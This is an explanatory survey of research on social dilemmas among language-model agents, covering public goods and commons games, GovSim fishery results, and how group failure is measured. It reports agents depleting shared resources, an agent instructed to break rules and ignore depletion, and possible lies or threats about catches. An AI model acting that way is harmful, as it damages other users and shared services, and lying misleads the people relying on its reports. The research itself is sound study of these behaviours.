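# Social dilemmas among self-interested language-model agents in open-ended environments

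## What is a social dilemma, and what does it mean to leave agents without roles or rules?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting in its own interest, but if they all do so, they end up worse off than if all had held back or contributed. Overfishing is the textbook case, because each boat does better by catching more, but if every boat does so, the fish run out. Psychologists, economists and biologists have studied social dilemmas for decades, mostly in people. More recently, researchers have begun to place language-model agents in them. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions in an environment and receives the results.

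Automated systems already strain shared resources outside the laboratory. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, cite programs that gather training data for language models. These programs competed to download from small code-hosting sites and accidentally sent so much traffic that some sites went down.

### A game for five players

The public goods game reduces the problem to one choice. Each of five players holds one unit and either puts it into a common pot or keeps it. The pot doubles, and all five players split it equally, whether or not they paid in. A player's payoff is therefore

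(2 × number of contributors ÷ 5) + 1 for anyone who keeps their unit.

This is the formula that Willis and colleagues use, with their multiplier of 2 and a group of five. It gives the following payoffs:

| Other players who contribute | Payoff for contributing | Payoff for keeping the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Keeping the unit pays 0.6 more in every row. A contributor gives up 1 and gets back only 0.4, its fifth of the doubled unit, while the other 1.6 goes to the rest of the group. So a player who cares only about its own payoff keeps its unit, whatever it expects the others to do. If all five do this, each ends with 1, but if all five contributed, each would end with 2. Payoffs range from 0.4 for a lone contributor to 2.6 for a lone defector.

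Contributing in this game is cooperating, which means giving something up to benefit the group. Keeping the unit is defecting, and collecting a share of the pot without contributing is free-riding. The game meets both conditions that the psychologist Robyn Dawes set for a social dilemma in his review of the field, *Social Dilemmas* (1980). Each individual must get a higher payoff from defecting no matter what the others do, and everyone must be better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

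A smaller group can also profit by contributing on its own. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) treated the minimum size of such a group as a basic property of any many-person dilemma. In the five-player game, the minimum is three, because three contributors get 1.2 each, more than the 1 they would get if nobody contributed, while two contributors get only 0.8 each. But when three contribute, the two free-riders get 2.2 each, and any one contributor would gain 0.6 by dropping out.

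All of this describes a single round. If the same players meet repeatedly, a player can base its contribution on what the others did before, so defecting now may leave it worse off later. This can help two players cooperate, because each can respond directly to the other's moves. It is harder to use in a large group, where withholding a contribution hurts the members who contribute as well as the free-riders.

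### Fear, greed and the Schelling diagram

Plotting the last two columns of the table against the number of other contributors gives a Schelling diagram. For the five-player game, the diagram has two parallel rising lines, with the line for defecting 0.6 above the line for cooperating. Schelling diagrams replace the payoff grids of two-player game theory, which become unmanageable as players are added.

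Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used such curves to define a dilemma for any number of players. Write C(n) for a player's payoff from cooperating when n of the others cooperate, and D(n) for its payoff from defecting. With N players in all, the conditions are:

- Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: C(N − 1) > D(0).
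- Mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator: C(N − 1) > C(0).
- Defection tempts through fear, greed or both. Fear means that D(n) > C(n) when few others cooperate, so that cooperating invites exploitation. Greed means that D(n) > C(n) when most others cooperate, so that exploiting them pays.

Fear means that defecting yields more than cooperating at the left end of the diagram, and greed means that it does so at the right end. The five-player game has both fear and greed.

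*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives standard payoffs for three two-player games that differ in whether greed, fear or both give players a reason to defect. Both motives are present in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In the Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and defecting against a cooperator gives only 3, so nobody has a reason to exploit a reliable partner. Fear remains, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0. In Chicken, only greed remains, because exploiting a cooperator gives 4 and mutual cooperation gives 3, while mutual defection gives 0, less than the 1 that an exploited player gets.

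All three of these games meet the looser definition of Hughes and colleagues, but only the Prisoner's Dilemma meets Dawes's, because in the other two the better choice depends on what the partner does. The looser definition matters in practice because trustworthy assurance that others will cooperate is enough to remove fear, but it does not reduce greed and may even increase it.

Some games mix the cases. In the collective risk game of Willis and colleagues, everyone receives a benefit of 2 if at least half the group contributes, and each player who does not contribute keeps 1. With five players, the threshold is three. If exactly two others contribute, a player has a selfish reason to contribute, because doing so raises their own payoff from 1 to 2. Otherwise, keeping the unit yields 1 more than contributing, so the payoff curves for the two choices cross.

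A Schelling diagram is harder to draw when the environment has no action labelled "cooperate". Leibo and colleagues argued that when players make many moves, cooperativeness is a property of a policy, or a player's whole way of choosing actions. They called this kind of dilemma a sequential social dilemma. To plot one, researchers need players that reliably cooperate and players that reliably defect. Hughes and colleagues produced them by altering the environment. In one game, they removed some players' ability to do the communal work, and in another, they barred some players from harvesting where the resource was thin. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, still used Schelling diagrams to check that a newer suite of test worlds contained real dilemmas.

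### Giving, taking and merely matching

Social dilemmas come in two broad kinds. In a public goods dilemma, an individual gives something up to supply something that everyone enjoys, such as a clean river. In a commons dilemma, an individual is tempted to take from a stock that everyone needs. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes such a stock, a common-pool resource, as one where keeping others out is difficult or impossible and whatever one user takes is no longer there for the rest.

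In a commons, what players take now affects how much they can take later. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, restrained players each take a fixed fraction of the stock and intensive players take twice as much. The remaining stock then regrows, faster when about half the full stock is left than when little is. With five players and a full stock of 20, if everyone is restrained, each takes 2, leaving 10 units, and the stock grows back to 20. If one player takes 4 instead, 8 units remain and the stock recovers only to 17.6. That player gains 2 extra units immediately, but a restrained share in the next round falls from 2 to 1.76 for everyone. If all five take 4, the stock drops to zero and stays there.

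One player cannot protect the others by holding back. As Perolat and colleagues point out, an agent that foresees the depletion and holds back loses its own harvest and still suffers when the others deplete the resource. In a public goods game, by contrast, a single contributor still produces something, though at its own expense.

A coordination problem differs from both because the agents want the same outcome and fail only if their actions do not fit together, as when two people in a corridor step the same way. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) tested this with simulated robots on a grid, each of which had to reach a different goal. When several robots wanted the same goal, each one's copy of a language model named the robot that should have it, without consulting the others, and all the robots received the same payoff. Across 8,511 conflicts,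 copies of five of the seven models agreed at the first attempt more than 90% of the time. The best model's rate was 99.0% and the worst's was 60.6%. The conditions favoured agreement because the copies were identical and the prompts told them so. More importantly, no robot could gain by breaking the agreement, so the high scores are not evidence that the same models would hold back in a social dilemma, for example by leaving fish in a shared lake.

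The distinction also affects how to interpret a failure. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note that a bad result in a game of pure cooperation can only come from a lack of ability, because nobody has a reason to defect. In a dilemma, the same result could come from poor coordination or from competent pursuit of private gain, and an experiment that reports only the bad result cannot show which.

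### Where the test worlds came from

Researchers now test language models in worlds derived from experiments with reinforcement learning, a method that trains a program by trial and error using a numerical reward. The agents in those experiments were small neural networks without language. Each learned only from its own reward, so its self-interest came from training.

Leibo and colleagues built two games, each for two learners. In Gathering, players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. Learners became aggressive when apples were scarce and mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are near it at the capture. Learners with larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that the harder skill to learn is aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and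 hunting together in Wolfpack, so a larger network helped with whichever behaviour was harder. This result could not have been predicted from a payoff grid alone.

Perolat and colleagues studied a commons game in which apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that the players strip bare never recovers during that episode. A single agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably, but groups at first did not. For about 900 episodes, the groups harvested too clumsily to deplete the apples. Then they became efficient, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. The comparison with the lone agent is useful because it shows that the learning method could find a sustainable policy when no one else was harvesting.

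The group's harvest later recovered because the agents learned to hit one another with a beam that removed its target for 25 steps. This left fewer agents harvesting at any moment, so the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the learned behaviour was much less sustainable. The recovery of a resource is therefore weak evidence that agents have learned restraint.

Hughes and colleagues supplied the two games that later work has used most directly. Harvest is a commons game much like the one just described. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if someone leaves it to clear waste from the water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. Ordinary self-interested learners failed in both games. Groups did better when the researchers added a penalty for earning more than others, which they liken to guilt, or for earning less, which they liken to envy. In Harvest, one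 "envious" agent among five was enough to help, because it punished the others for overharvesting. Since the researchers built these motives into the agents, the improvement does not show that self-interested agents can solve the dilemma on their own.

### What a language-model agent is, and whose interest it serves

A language model on its own turns text into text. To make it an agent, engineers wrap it in a program that van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness writes the prompt, passes the model's answer to the environment, stores memory and runs any tools, such as a code interpreter or a web browser. Changing any of these may change the agent's behaviour, even if the model stays the same.

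*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts language-model agents into extended versions of Cleanup and Harvest. At each step the model receives a standing prompt with the rules and the reply format, and a new message with the nearby part of the map, the available actions, a record of what the agent's own actions have done so far, what it has seen others do, and its own notes. The model replies with one action and at most one change to the notes. It cannot send messages to the other agents or see their scores. After each trial it condenses its notes into a few lessons for the next. The agent keeps what it learns during play in those notes and records, whereas a reinforcement learner stores its experience in its network.

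Agents in such a system can be self-interested because they were instructed to be. Willis and colleagues asked models for strategies under two attitudes, one described with words such as "selfish" and "opportunistic" and the other with words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial". When an agent has been told to be selfish, its behavior may not reflect the model's own leanings.

The environment can also supply the motive by rewarding each agent for its own results. In OpenSocialJax, an agent earns reward only for apples it collects itself. Reward works differently here than in the older experiments, which used reinforcement learners. It changes a reinforcement learner's network until the rewarded behaviour dominates, whereas a language model whose network stays fixed during play responds to reward only as far as its prompt and earlier training incline it to.

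An agent's self-interest can also come from its user. Willis and colleagues imagine many AI assistants that share one online service with limited capacity, each working for a different person. An assistant can send as many requests as possible, or hold back so that the service stays fast for everyone. The assistants do not know one another and cannot negotiate, and they decide too quickly for people to approve each decision. The service can clog even if no assistant has desires of its own, because acting only for its own user is enough to make an assistant a self-interested player.

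### Four meanings of "open-ended"

Researchers call an environment open-ended when its possible actions, its rules or the course of events are not fully specified for the agents in advance. The term covers at least four features, and few experiments have all of them.

"Open-ended" can refer to free-form action. A player in a building game such as Minecraft can dig, build, fight or hand over goods in any order, whereas a player in the public goods game has two options.

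Leaving agents without rules can mean hiding the rules from them. In the OpenSocialJax version of Cleanup, agents pick up tools of four kinds, and their last two pickups form an ordered pair, which makes 16 possible pairs. Seven of the pairs clean some type of waste, and the other nine do nothing. The assignment changes from episode to episode, with 57,657,600 possibilities. The agents have a short list of actions but aren't told which assignment applies, so they must find out what the actions do.

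"Open-ended" can also mean long-running. Habits, reputations and institutions take time to form, and mistakes in managing a slow-growing resource take time to show. The last meaning is that talk is unscripted, so agents may bargain, promise, threaten or gossip as they like. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) adds a related idea, that interaction is open-ended when agents have independent or evolving goals. The best-known example it gives is a simulated town of 25 language-model agents who developed daily routines and organised a Valentine's Day party.

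An environment can have some of these features without the others. OpenSocialJax hides its rules from agents but doesn't let them talk to each other. Agents in the town talked a great deal, but their private gain did not conflict with a common good. A result about one kind of openness should therefore be tested again before it is applied to another.

### What roles and rules normally supply

Many multi-agent systems avoid the problem by giving each agent a role. MetaGPT, a framework for writing software, assigns its agents the roles of product manager, architect, engineer and tester, and each hands a finished document to the next. Other systems pair a planner with a worker, or a writer with a reviewer. Van Duijn and colleagues contrast these with worlds that assign no roles, where researchers study what structure arises by itself. They consider this a difference of degree, since even the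 most permissive simulation has a designer who chose the map, the characters and the prompts.

Predefined roles supply a division of labour. In Cleanup, somebody has to clean the river, and whoever does so can't collect apples in the meantime. If the prompt names one agent as the cleaner, the job gets done, but the experimenter learns only that the agent follows instructions. Roles also have effects of their own, some of them harmful. Van Duijn and colleagues report a simulated prison in which assigning agents to be guards and prisoners was enough to bring out abusive behaviour.

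Agents also learn from roles and rules what to expect of each other. Dawes concluded from experiments with people that cooperation depends on understanding the dilemma and on having some reason to believe that others will not defect. A rule can provide that reason, as in Schelling's example of ice-hockey players. Most of them went without helmets, partly because helmets might put a player at a disadvantage and partly because the others went without. One told *Newsweek* that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind.

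Finally, rules can change the payoffs through enforcement. In the five-player game, a fine of 0.7 for keeping the unit would outweigh the 0.6 gained by keeping it, so contributing would become the selfish choice. But each player gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if everyone defects, so policing that costs each player more than 1 leaves them worse off than if everyone had defected. Dawes argues that coercion in human societies is also expensive and sometimes costs more than the cooperation is worth.

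Agents without assigned roles or enforced rules may still follow norms, because language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing about fairness, fishing quotas and taking turns. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that when agents in an open world settle on a convention, it can be hard to tell whether it came from their interaction or from the models' training. "Without roles or rules" therefore describes only what the designer left out of the environment.

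GovSim is a simulation in which a society of language-model agents draws on a shared resource and negotiates over its use. Zhang and colleagues describe Artificial Leviathan as a setting in which agents begin in self-interested anarchy and can hand power to an authority.

| Setting | What is open | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering and Wolfpack (Leibo and colleagues) | How to cooperate or defect, learned move by move | Two learners, map, rewards; no talk |
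| Cleanup and Harvest (Hughes and colleagues) | The same, plus whether to punish others | Five learners, growth rules, reward for apples; no talk |
| Public goods, collective risk and common-pool games (Willis and colleagues) | The strategy, which the model writes in words and then in code | Two actions, known payoffs, 20 rounds, anonymity; no talk |
| OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest (Guo and colleagues) | Hidden rules for agents to discover; their notes | List of actions, five trials of at most 400 steps; no talk |
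| GovSim | Negotiation over use of the resource | One shared resource |
| Simulated town | Talk, routines, relationships | The town and its 25 agents |
| Artificial Leviathan | Talk, agreements, who holds authority | A world built around resources; self-interest at the start |

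## How is the failure of a group of agents measured?

In the five-player public goods game, the total payoff measures how badly a group has failed, since the group ends a round with 5 units when it could have had 10. Worlds with a map or a regrowing resource are harder to score because a group can do well in one respect and badly in another. In the apple-harvesting game of Perolat and colleagues, the harvest recovered only as agents learned to knock one another out of play. In a variant where only one of the twelve agents could do this, that agent drove the others out of part of the map, harvested there sustainably and collected more than they did.

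Perolat and colleagues concluded that no single number can adequately describe a group whose members' interests partly conflict. They recorded four measures: the total harvest, how equally the agents shared it, the average time at which the agents collected it, and the average number of agents in play at any moment, which the researchers called peace.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adapted this approach to language models for GovSim. In GovSim's fishery scenario, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, five agents privately choose how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. A run lasts 12 months unless the stock collapses first. The group can catch up to half the stock each month without shrinking it, which is 50 tons from a full lake, or 10 per agent.

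### Total payoff and efficiency

The total payoff is the sum of what all agents receive over all rounds. It grows with the number of agents and the length of the game, so researchers usually scale it. GovSim's efficiency compares the total catch with 12 months of the largest sustainable catch from a full lake:

efficiency = 1 − max(0, 12 × 50 − total catch) ÷ (12 × 50)

If each agent takes 10 tons every month, the group catches 600 tons and its efficiency is 100%. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, they empty the lake, and their total catch of 100 tons gives an efficiency of 16.7%. The true maximum is 650 tons, because a group could fish sustainably for 11 months and empty the lake in the twelfth, but the formula doesn't count the extra 50 tons.

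Willis and colleagues use the worst possible total as well as the best:

welfare efficiency = (total − worst total) ÷ (best total − worst total)

Over 20 rounds of the five-player public goods game, the group's total payoff ranges from 100, when everyone always defects, to 200. The efficiency scale starts at that minimum, so a group that always defects scores 0%. On a scale that starts from zero payoff, like GovSim's, the same group would score 50%, so efficiencies from the two studies are not comparable.

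A group can score 0 even when some of its members cooperate. In one collective risk game, at least three of five players must contribute for everyone to receive 2. The best total in a round is 12 (a score of 1), when exactly three contribute, and the worst is 3 (a score of 0), when only two do. If everyone defects, the total is 5 and the score is 0.22. If everyone contributes, the total is 10 and the score is only 0.78, because two of the contributions were unnecessary.

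### How long the resource lasts

Survival time is the number of months before the stock collapses, and the survival rate is the share of runs that last all 12. These names are not standard, and *Theory of Scene* (2026) defines "survival" as the survival time divided by 12 months. If every run collapsed after six months, survival would be 50%, but the survival rate would be zero. The survival rate is also coarse when there are few runs. Piatti and colleagues ran each experiment five times, so one run changes the rate by 20 percentage points. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) used three runs to check the original results in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, so one run changes the rate by 33 points.

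A group can survive while catching less than the lake could sustain. Five agents who take 5 tons each keep the lake full for 12 months but catch only half of what they could have. Piatti and colleagues noticed that agents running on some models, such as GPT-4-turbo, tended to argue for lower limits than the lake required.

Measuring survival also doesn't show how a group survived. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) studied a harsher fishery that eventually could not feed all five agents. The share of runs that reached the end without anyone starving rose to 27.5% with either longer reasoning or a stocked treasury. All 11 successful groups with longer reasoning had removed members, while 10 of the 11 with the treasury had kept all five.

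### How equally agents share the payoff

The Gini coefficient compares every agent's total with every other agent's. With N agents and totals R, it is

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| ÷ (2N × ΣᵢRᵢ)

Suppose five agents earn 4, 4, 4, 4 and 24. The 24 differs from each of the others by 20, and the formula counts each of these four pairs twice, so the differences sum to 160. The total payoff is 40, so the denominator is 2 × 5 × 40 = 400, and the Gini coefficient is 160 / 400 = 0.4. With five agents, the Gini coefficient cannot exceed 0.8, its value when one agent has everything.

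GovSim reports equality, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The five agents who emptied the lake in the first month scored a perfect 1 because they each caught 20 tons. The coefficient is also unstable when there is little to share. If a team of five eats only one apple in total, its Gini coefficient is 0.8, whatever the agents were trying to do. Guo and colleagues give a similar warning about the weakest teams in OpenSocialJax, the suite of test worlds with hidden rules.

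### Over-usage, and a problem with its formula

Over-usage should show how often agents take too much. Piatti and colleagues print it as

over-usage = number of catches larger than f(t) ÷ number of catches larger than zero

The paper defines f(t) as the most that can be taken in month t without leaving a smaller stock for the next month. This limit is for the whole group and is 50 tons when the lake is full, but the over-usage formula compares it with one agent's catch. Read literally, the formula gives an over-usage of 0% when five agents take 20 tons each and empty the lake. Elsewhere in the paper, f is a limit for one agent. For example, in a version about factories on a river, the prompt sets it at 10 units per owner.

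The published results do not fit the literal reading either. Piatti and colleagues report over-usage of 35% to 39% for groups that collapsed in the first month. Only one agent can catch more than 50 tons from a lake that holds 100, so if all five agents catch something, over-usage cannot exceed 20%. The calculation may have used each agent's equal share as the limit, or it may have counted the amounts agents asked for, which can add up to more than the lake holds. Until someone settles this, GovSim's over-usage figures are safer to use for ranking its groups than as literal percentages.

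An equal-share limit has a flaw of its own, as the last row here shows:

| What the five agents do | Total catch | Efficiency | Months survived | Gini | Over-usage, limit of 50 | Over-usage, limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 10 tons each, every month | 600 | 100% | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Take 5 tons each, every month | 300 | 50% | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Take 20 tons each in month one | 100 | 16.7% | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
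| One takes 50 every month, the rest nothing | 600 | 100% | 12 | 0.8 | 0% | 100% |

In the last row, one agent takes far more than its share, but the lake refills every month. To tell whether the group is depleting the stock, researchers have to compare its combined catch with f(t).

Errors of this kind are harder to notice in a combined score. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares one agent's catch with f(t) in the same way, then merges five GovSim measures into one number. Survival time, survival rate and avoiding over-usage count for a quarter each, and total gain and equality for an eighth each. With a limit of 50, the group that emptied the lake in month one would score about 0.42 out of 1. Most of that would be the 0.25 it wrongly received for avoiding over-usage and the 0.125 it received for perfect equality.

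### Free-riding or a division of labour?

Payoffs do not show who did the work. For the river-cleaning game in OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues calculate an effective number of cleaners:

effective number = 1 ÷ Σs²

where s is each agent's share of the team's cleaning. If five agents do 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 of the work, the squares add up to 0.42 and the effective number is about 2.4. It is 5 when everyone cleans equally and 1 when one agent does everything.

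A fall from 5 to 2.4 might mean that some agents have started to free-ride, or that the team has sensibly let its best cleaners clean while the others harvest. The formula uses only each agent's share of the cleaning, so it gives the same result whether the team cleared 10 tiles or 1,000. Guo and colleagues therefore compare total cleaning in the second and fifth trials, leaving out the first because agents are still learning how the tools work. Specialisation is the likelier explanation if total cleaning and returns stay steady, and free-riding is likelier if both fall. Some teams are hard to classify, such as one that cleaned only slightly less but earned less.

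Specialisation can still disadvantage the cleaner, who may spend the whole trial at the river while the others eat. Detecting this requires comparing each agent's return with its share of the work. Guo and colleagues measure that share by counting tiles cleared, which can be misleading. In their game, agents must lighten dark waste twice before anyone can clear it, so an agent that spends its time lightening waste for a teammate may appear to have contributed nothing.

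### Defection or incompetence?

Agents may empty a lake because they are greedy or because they can't work out how much is safe to take. One way to distinguish these causes is to test the relevant skills separately. Piatti and colleagues gave models four sets of 150 problems. One set tested whether a model understood the simulation's rules, and another whether it chose a sustainable catch without any discussion. The other two tested whether it could calculate the sustainable limit, either when told that everyone would harvest equally or when it had to predict what others would do.

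Scores on all four tests predicted survival time. The test of choosing a sustainable catch was the strongest predictor, accounting for 92% of the variation between models, against 69% to 82% for the others. Even the best models chose a sustainable catch at most 30% of the time. These results suggest that poor foresight explains much of the failure of these models, which date from 2024 or earlier. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test involves nearly the same decision as the game, and a model could fail it through greed as easily as through bad arithmetic. The tests of rules and calculation measure ability more directly, but a model that is better at arithmetic may also be better at much else.

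Researchers can also compare a team with a scripted program. For the harvesting game in OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues wrote one that eats apples as soon as it can. If a team of language models earns no more than this program, any restraint it shows is not increasing its earnings. But a team that earns more has not necessarily held back for the group's sake. Apples in this game change in value as they ripen, so an agent can beat the program just by picking them at the right time. Guo and colleagues therefore also record when the last apple is eaten.

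They also separate knowing the rules from using them. By the fifth trial, teams knew between 63% and 78% of the apple values, but the share of apples they ate at the most valuable stage ranged from 35% to 72%. Eating an apple too early may be a mistake, but it may also be a reasonable choice if a rival would otherwise take it first, so the gap between knowledge and use does not measure incompetence alone.

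Willis and colleagues can examine strategies directly because each model describes its strategy in words before turning it into code. If the described strategy is to cooperate but the program defects, the fault is in the coding. They also run each program against every possible history of cooperation by three other players over up to six previous rounds, 5,461 histories in all. This gives a cooperation rate that does not depend on which partners the program happened to meet. Listing every history is possible because the players have two actions and see only how many others cooperated, but it would be impossible in a world like Minecraft.

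All of these comparisons assume that an agent scores higher by defecting, which researchers need to check. Guo and colleagues did so by telling some copies of GPT-6-Luna to care about the group and others to care only about their own score, then varying the number of cooperators from zero to five. In the harvesting game, the selfish agents scored higher at every mix. The river-cleaning game had greed but not fear, in the terms used earlier. An agent scored higher by defecting when the other four cooperated, but by cooperating when nobody else did, because no apples grow without cleaning.

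So if nobody in a team cleans the river, selfishness does not fully explain why, since a competent selfish agent would gain by starting. The agents may not know how to clean, or each may be waiting for another to do it. However, the check used only one model and three sampled worlds, and a less skilful model might not gain from being the only one to clean.

### Deception, coercion and the use of a model as judge

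Suppose that one agent in the fishery takes 20 tons a month and the other four take 7 each. The group catches 48 tons, the lake refills, efficiency is 96% and the Gini coefficient is about 0.22. The payoffs, and therefore these measures, would be the same whether the other four agreed to the arrangement, believed a lie about the first agent's catch or gave in to a threat.

Some uses of force and some lies can be counted directly. Perolat and colleagues' peace measure tracks one form of force by recording how often agents are out of play. Researchers can detect lies about catches by comparing what an agent says with what the environment recorded. GovSim allows this because experimenters can choose whether a moderator announces the real catches to the group.

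Threats, excuses and half-truths are harder to count, so researchers often ask a language model to label the transcripts. Piatti and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo sort each utterance into one of eight categories, such as sharing information, persuasion and punishment. One researcher labelled 100 random utterances by hand and agreed with the model on 72. With a sample that small, the true rate of agreement could be roughly 63% to 80%. GPT-4-turbo was also one of the models studied, so it labelled some of its own conversations.

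The check is weakest for coercion. Punishment and excuses together made up about 1% of utterances, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one example. None of the eight categories is for lying, so a false report of a catch would probably count as sharing information.

A judge is easier to trust if researchers also test it on text known not to contain the behaviour. Rehm did this with a simpler tool, a keyword search of the reasons agents gave for their votes. The search found mentions of removing a member in 66.7% of the reasons for votes on a law that would later remove one, and in 2.7% of the reasons for votes on an otherwise matching law that removed nobody.

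## Why do groups of agents exhaust a shared resource?

In 2024, Piatti and colleagues tested groups of agents in GovSim and told them to maximise their long-run income. Most groups still ran out of fish, grass or clean water within two months. Later studies repeated the experiment with other models, languages and payoffs, and their results help to distinguish depletion caused by greed from depletion caused by bad arithmetic or poor foresight.

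### The GovSim experiment

GovSim uses the same mathematical problem in three settings. In the fishery, five agents share the 100-ton lake described earlier. In the pasture, five shepherds decide how many flocks to send to 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare a month. In the pollution setting, five factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make, and each pallet pollutes 1% of a shared river. The grass and clean water regrow by the same rule as the fish, and none of the three recovers once it falls below 5 units.

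Each month, the agents first choose, privately and simultaneously, how much to harvest. If they ask for more than there is, the program hands out the units at random until none are left. A moderator then announces what everyone took, and the agents discuss whatever they like in a group chat. A group can therefore ruin the resource in the first harvest, before any discussion.

All five agents run on the same model and get the same instructions, which Piatti and colleagues worded to encourage neither greed nor restraint. The fishery prompt explains how fish reproduce, gives a worked example and sets the price of fish at $1,000 a ton. Each agent is told to earn as much as it can "in the long run", so it is instructed to be both self-interested and patient. The agents are not told that the simulation stops after 12 months, so they have no obvious reason to catch all the remaining fish in the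 last month.

Piatti and colleagues put the number of models at fifteen, although their results list sixteen, all from 2024 or earlier. Eleven of these never kept a resource going for the full 12 months, and on average their groups lost it in less than two. These are the survival rates of the other five:

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% |
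| Claude-3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% |

Each setting had only five runs per model, but some of the differences between settings are very large. Claude-3 Opus usually preserved the pasture but exhausted the river in the first month of every run. GPT-4-turbo always preserved the lake and never the pasture. Since the payoffs and the growth rule are the same in all three settings, a fixed degree of selfishness cannot explain these differences. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents track only fish, whereas in the other settings they must relate two quantities, such as sheep and grass. This explanation fits most of the models but not Claude-3 Opus, which did best with the pasture.

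### Silence and strangers

To test the effect of discussion, Piatti and colleagues removed it for the four models that had survived more than 10% of the time. Over-usage rose by about 22 percentage points, though the problem with its formula makes that figure hard to interpret. Survival time fell by only about one month on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.109).

The effect of removing discussion varied widely between settings. Without discussion, GPT-4o's survival time on the river fell from 9.2 months to 2.4, and Claude-3 Opus's on the pasture fell from 10.2 to 2.3. In the fishery, none of the four models did worse without discussion, and Qwen-110B's survival time rose from 6.6 months to 10.2. Discussion was therefore sometimes decisive, but the claim that it is key to success in GovSim is too strong.

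About 54% of what the agents said was negotiation, and in most conversations they agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. An agreed limit can help by giving weaker reasoners a number to choose, or by giving agents reason to expect that the others will hold back too. Removing the whole conversation removes both benefits, so this test cannot show which of them matters.

The greedy newcomer test used only GPT-4o. Four agents had three months to establish a way of sharing before a fifth joined them. The fifth agent's instructions described someone who just wants to make money, doesn't care if the lake runs out of fish and is willing to break rules. Survival fell from eight of fifteen runs (53.3%) to five (33.3%). All five fishery groups survived, while every group in the other two settings collapsed.

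In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then reduced it after the others argued with it. Conversation can therefore restrain even an agent instructed to be greedy, at least when its model is as agreeable as GPT-4o. But besides adding the newcomer, the experiment gave the four residents new instructions that described them as locals who care about their village and its people. If those instructions made them more careful, the newcomer alone would have reduced survival by more than the experiment measured.

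### Would a selfish agent empty the lake?

Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor foresight. On their account, the models do not work out how greedy actions will affect the whole group over time. They support this with a correlation of 0.83 between survival time and the ability to form beliefs about other agents. (Their detailed results give an R² of 0.82, which would mean a correlation of about 0.91.)

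The "forming beliefs" test measured less than its name suggests. Models had to give the most that each fisherman could catch without leaving fewer fish in the lake next month. They weren't given the hint that everyone would catch the same amount, but they could pass by assuming equal shares and dividing the total sustainable catch by five.

The foresight explanation has a sound economic basis, because a selfish agent with enough patience also wants the lake to last. Suppose the other four agents each catch 10 tons a month. An agent that takes the remaining 60 tons in the first month earns $60,000 and ends the fishery, while one that takes 10 tons a month earns $120,000 over the year. Emptying a lake that others are conserving earns an agent less, so a collapse does not by itself prove that the agents were selfish.

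Patience does not remove the dilemma, though. Suppose the same agent takes 12 tons instead of 10 for a single month. That leaves 48 tons, which grow back to 96, and the group must then catch 4 tons less than usual for the lake to refill. If all five share this cut equally, each gives up 0.8 tons, so the overfisher gains 1.2 tons overall and each of the others loses 0.8. A patient selfish agent therefore has reason to preserve the fish stock but also to take a little more than its share. And it gains nothing by holding back if the others are about to empty the lake.

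*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with a calculated benchmark for selfish behavior. Four copies of one model acted as electricity "prosumers", which both produce and consume power. They drew on a shared reserve that regrows fastest at a middling level. The researchers told each copy to keep its own supply running. The copies could not communicate or see what the others had put in or taken out. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3, slowing the regrowth step by step from abundance to scarcity.

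All three models preserved the reserve when the group's combined need was no more than the reserve's peak regrowth, but overdrew it when need was higher. When need was 1.2 times peak regrowth, the agents requested about as much as they needed, averaging 1.21 times peak regrowth over the first 12 rounds, even though the reserve could not keep supplying that amount.

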